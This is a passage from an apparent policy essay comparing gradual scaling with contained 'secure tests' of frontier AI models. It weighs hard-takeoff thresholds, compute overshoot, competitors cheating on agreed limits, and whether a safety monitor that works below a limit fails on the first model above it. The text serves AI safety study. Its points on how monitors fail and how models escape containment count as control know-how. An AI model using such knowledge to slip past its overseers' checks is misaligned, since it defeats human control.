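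| If growth is gradual | Works well and is cheaper | Mostly reveals what later releases would have shown |
| If a hard takeoff is possible | May put a model past the threshold into use | May give warning, if the setting holds |

Both approaches move in small steps, since a well-run secure test has a checkpoint at each doubling of effective compute. But the secure test leaves out the experience of using each model before building the next. If growth is gradual, that experience is very valuable, and the case for small steps is strong. The delay would make people wait longer for new medicines and for the defensive uses that Pachocki wants.

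If a hard takeoff has a threshold, small steps limit how far a company can overshoot it. If each step at most quadruples effective compute, the first model past the threshold has at most four times the effective compute needed to reach it. This helps if a model just past the threshold is still controllable, but not if a tiny gain in compute produces a huge gain in ability. Customers or staff might then already be using the model when its behaviour changed, whereas a model in a secure test would at least start out contained.

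Small steps also depend more on other companies cooperating. If growth is gradual, a competitor that ignores an agreed limit gains a modest lead that the others may be able to close. In a hard takeoff, its lead could be decisive. The agreement would therefore need the widest membership and the strictest inspections when companies and countries had the most to gain by cheating.

A secure test could also help show whether it is safe to resume after an agreed limit. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence of this. A new monitor might work on every model below the limit and fail on the first one above it, so tests on weaker models could not settle whether it would still work. The companies could let one developer, under outside supervision, train a model a single step past the limit and try the monitor on it, while keeping the model out of AI research. A model from a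 fourfold step should be much easier to contain than one from a 256-fold step.
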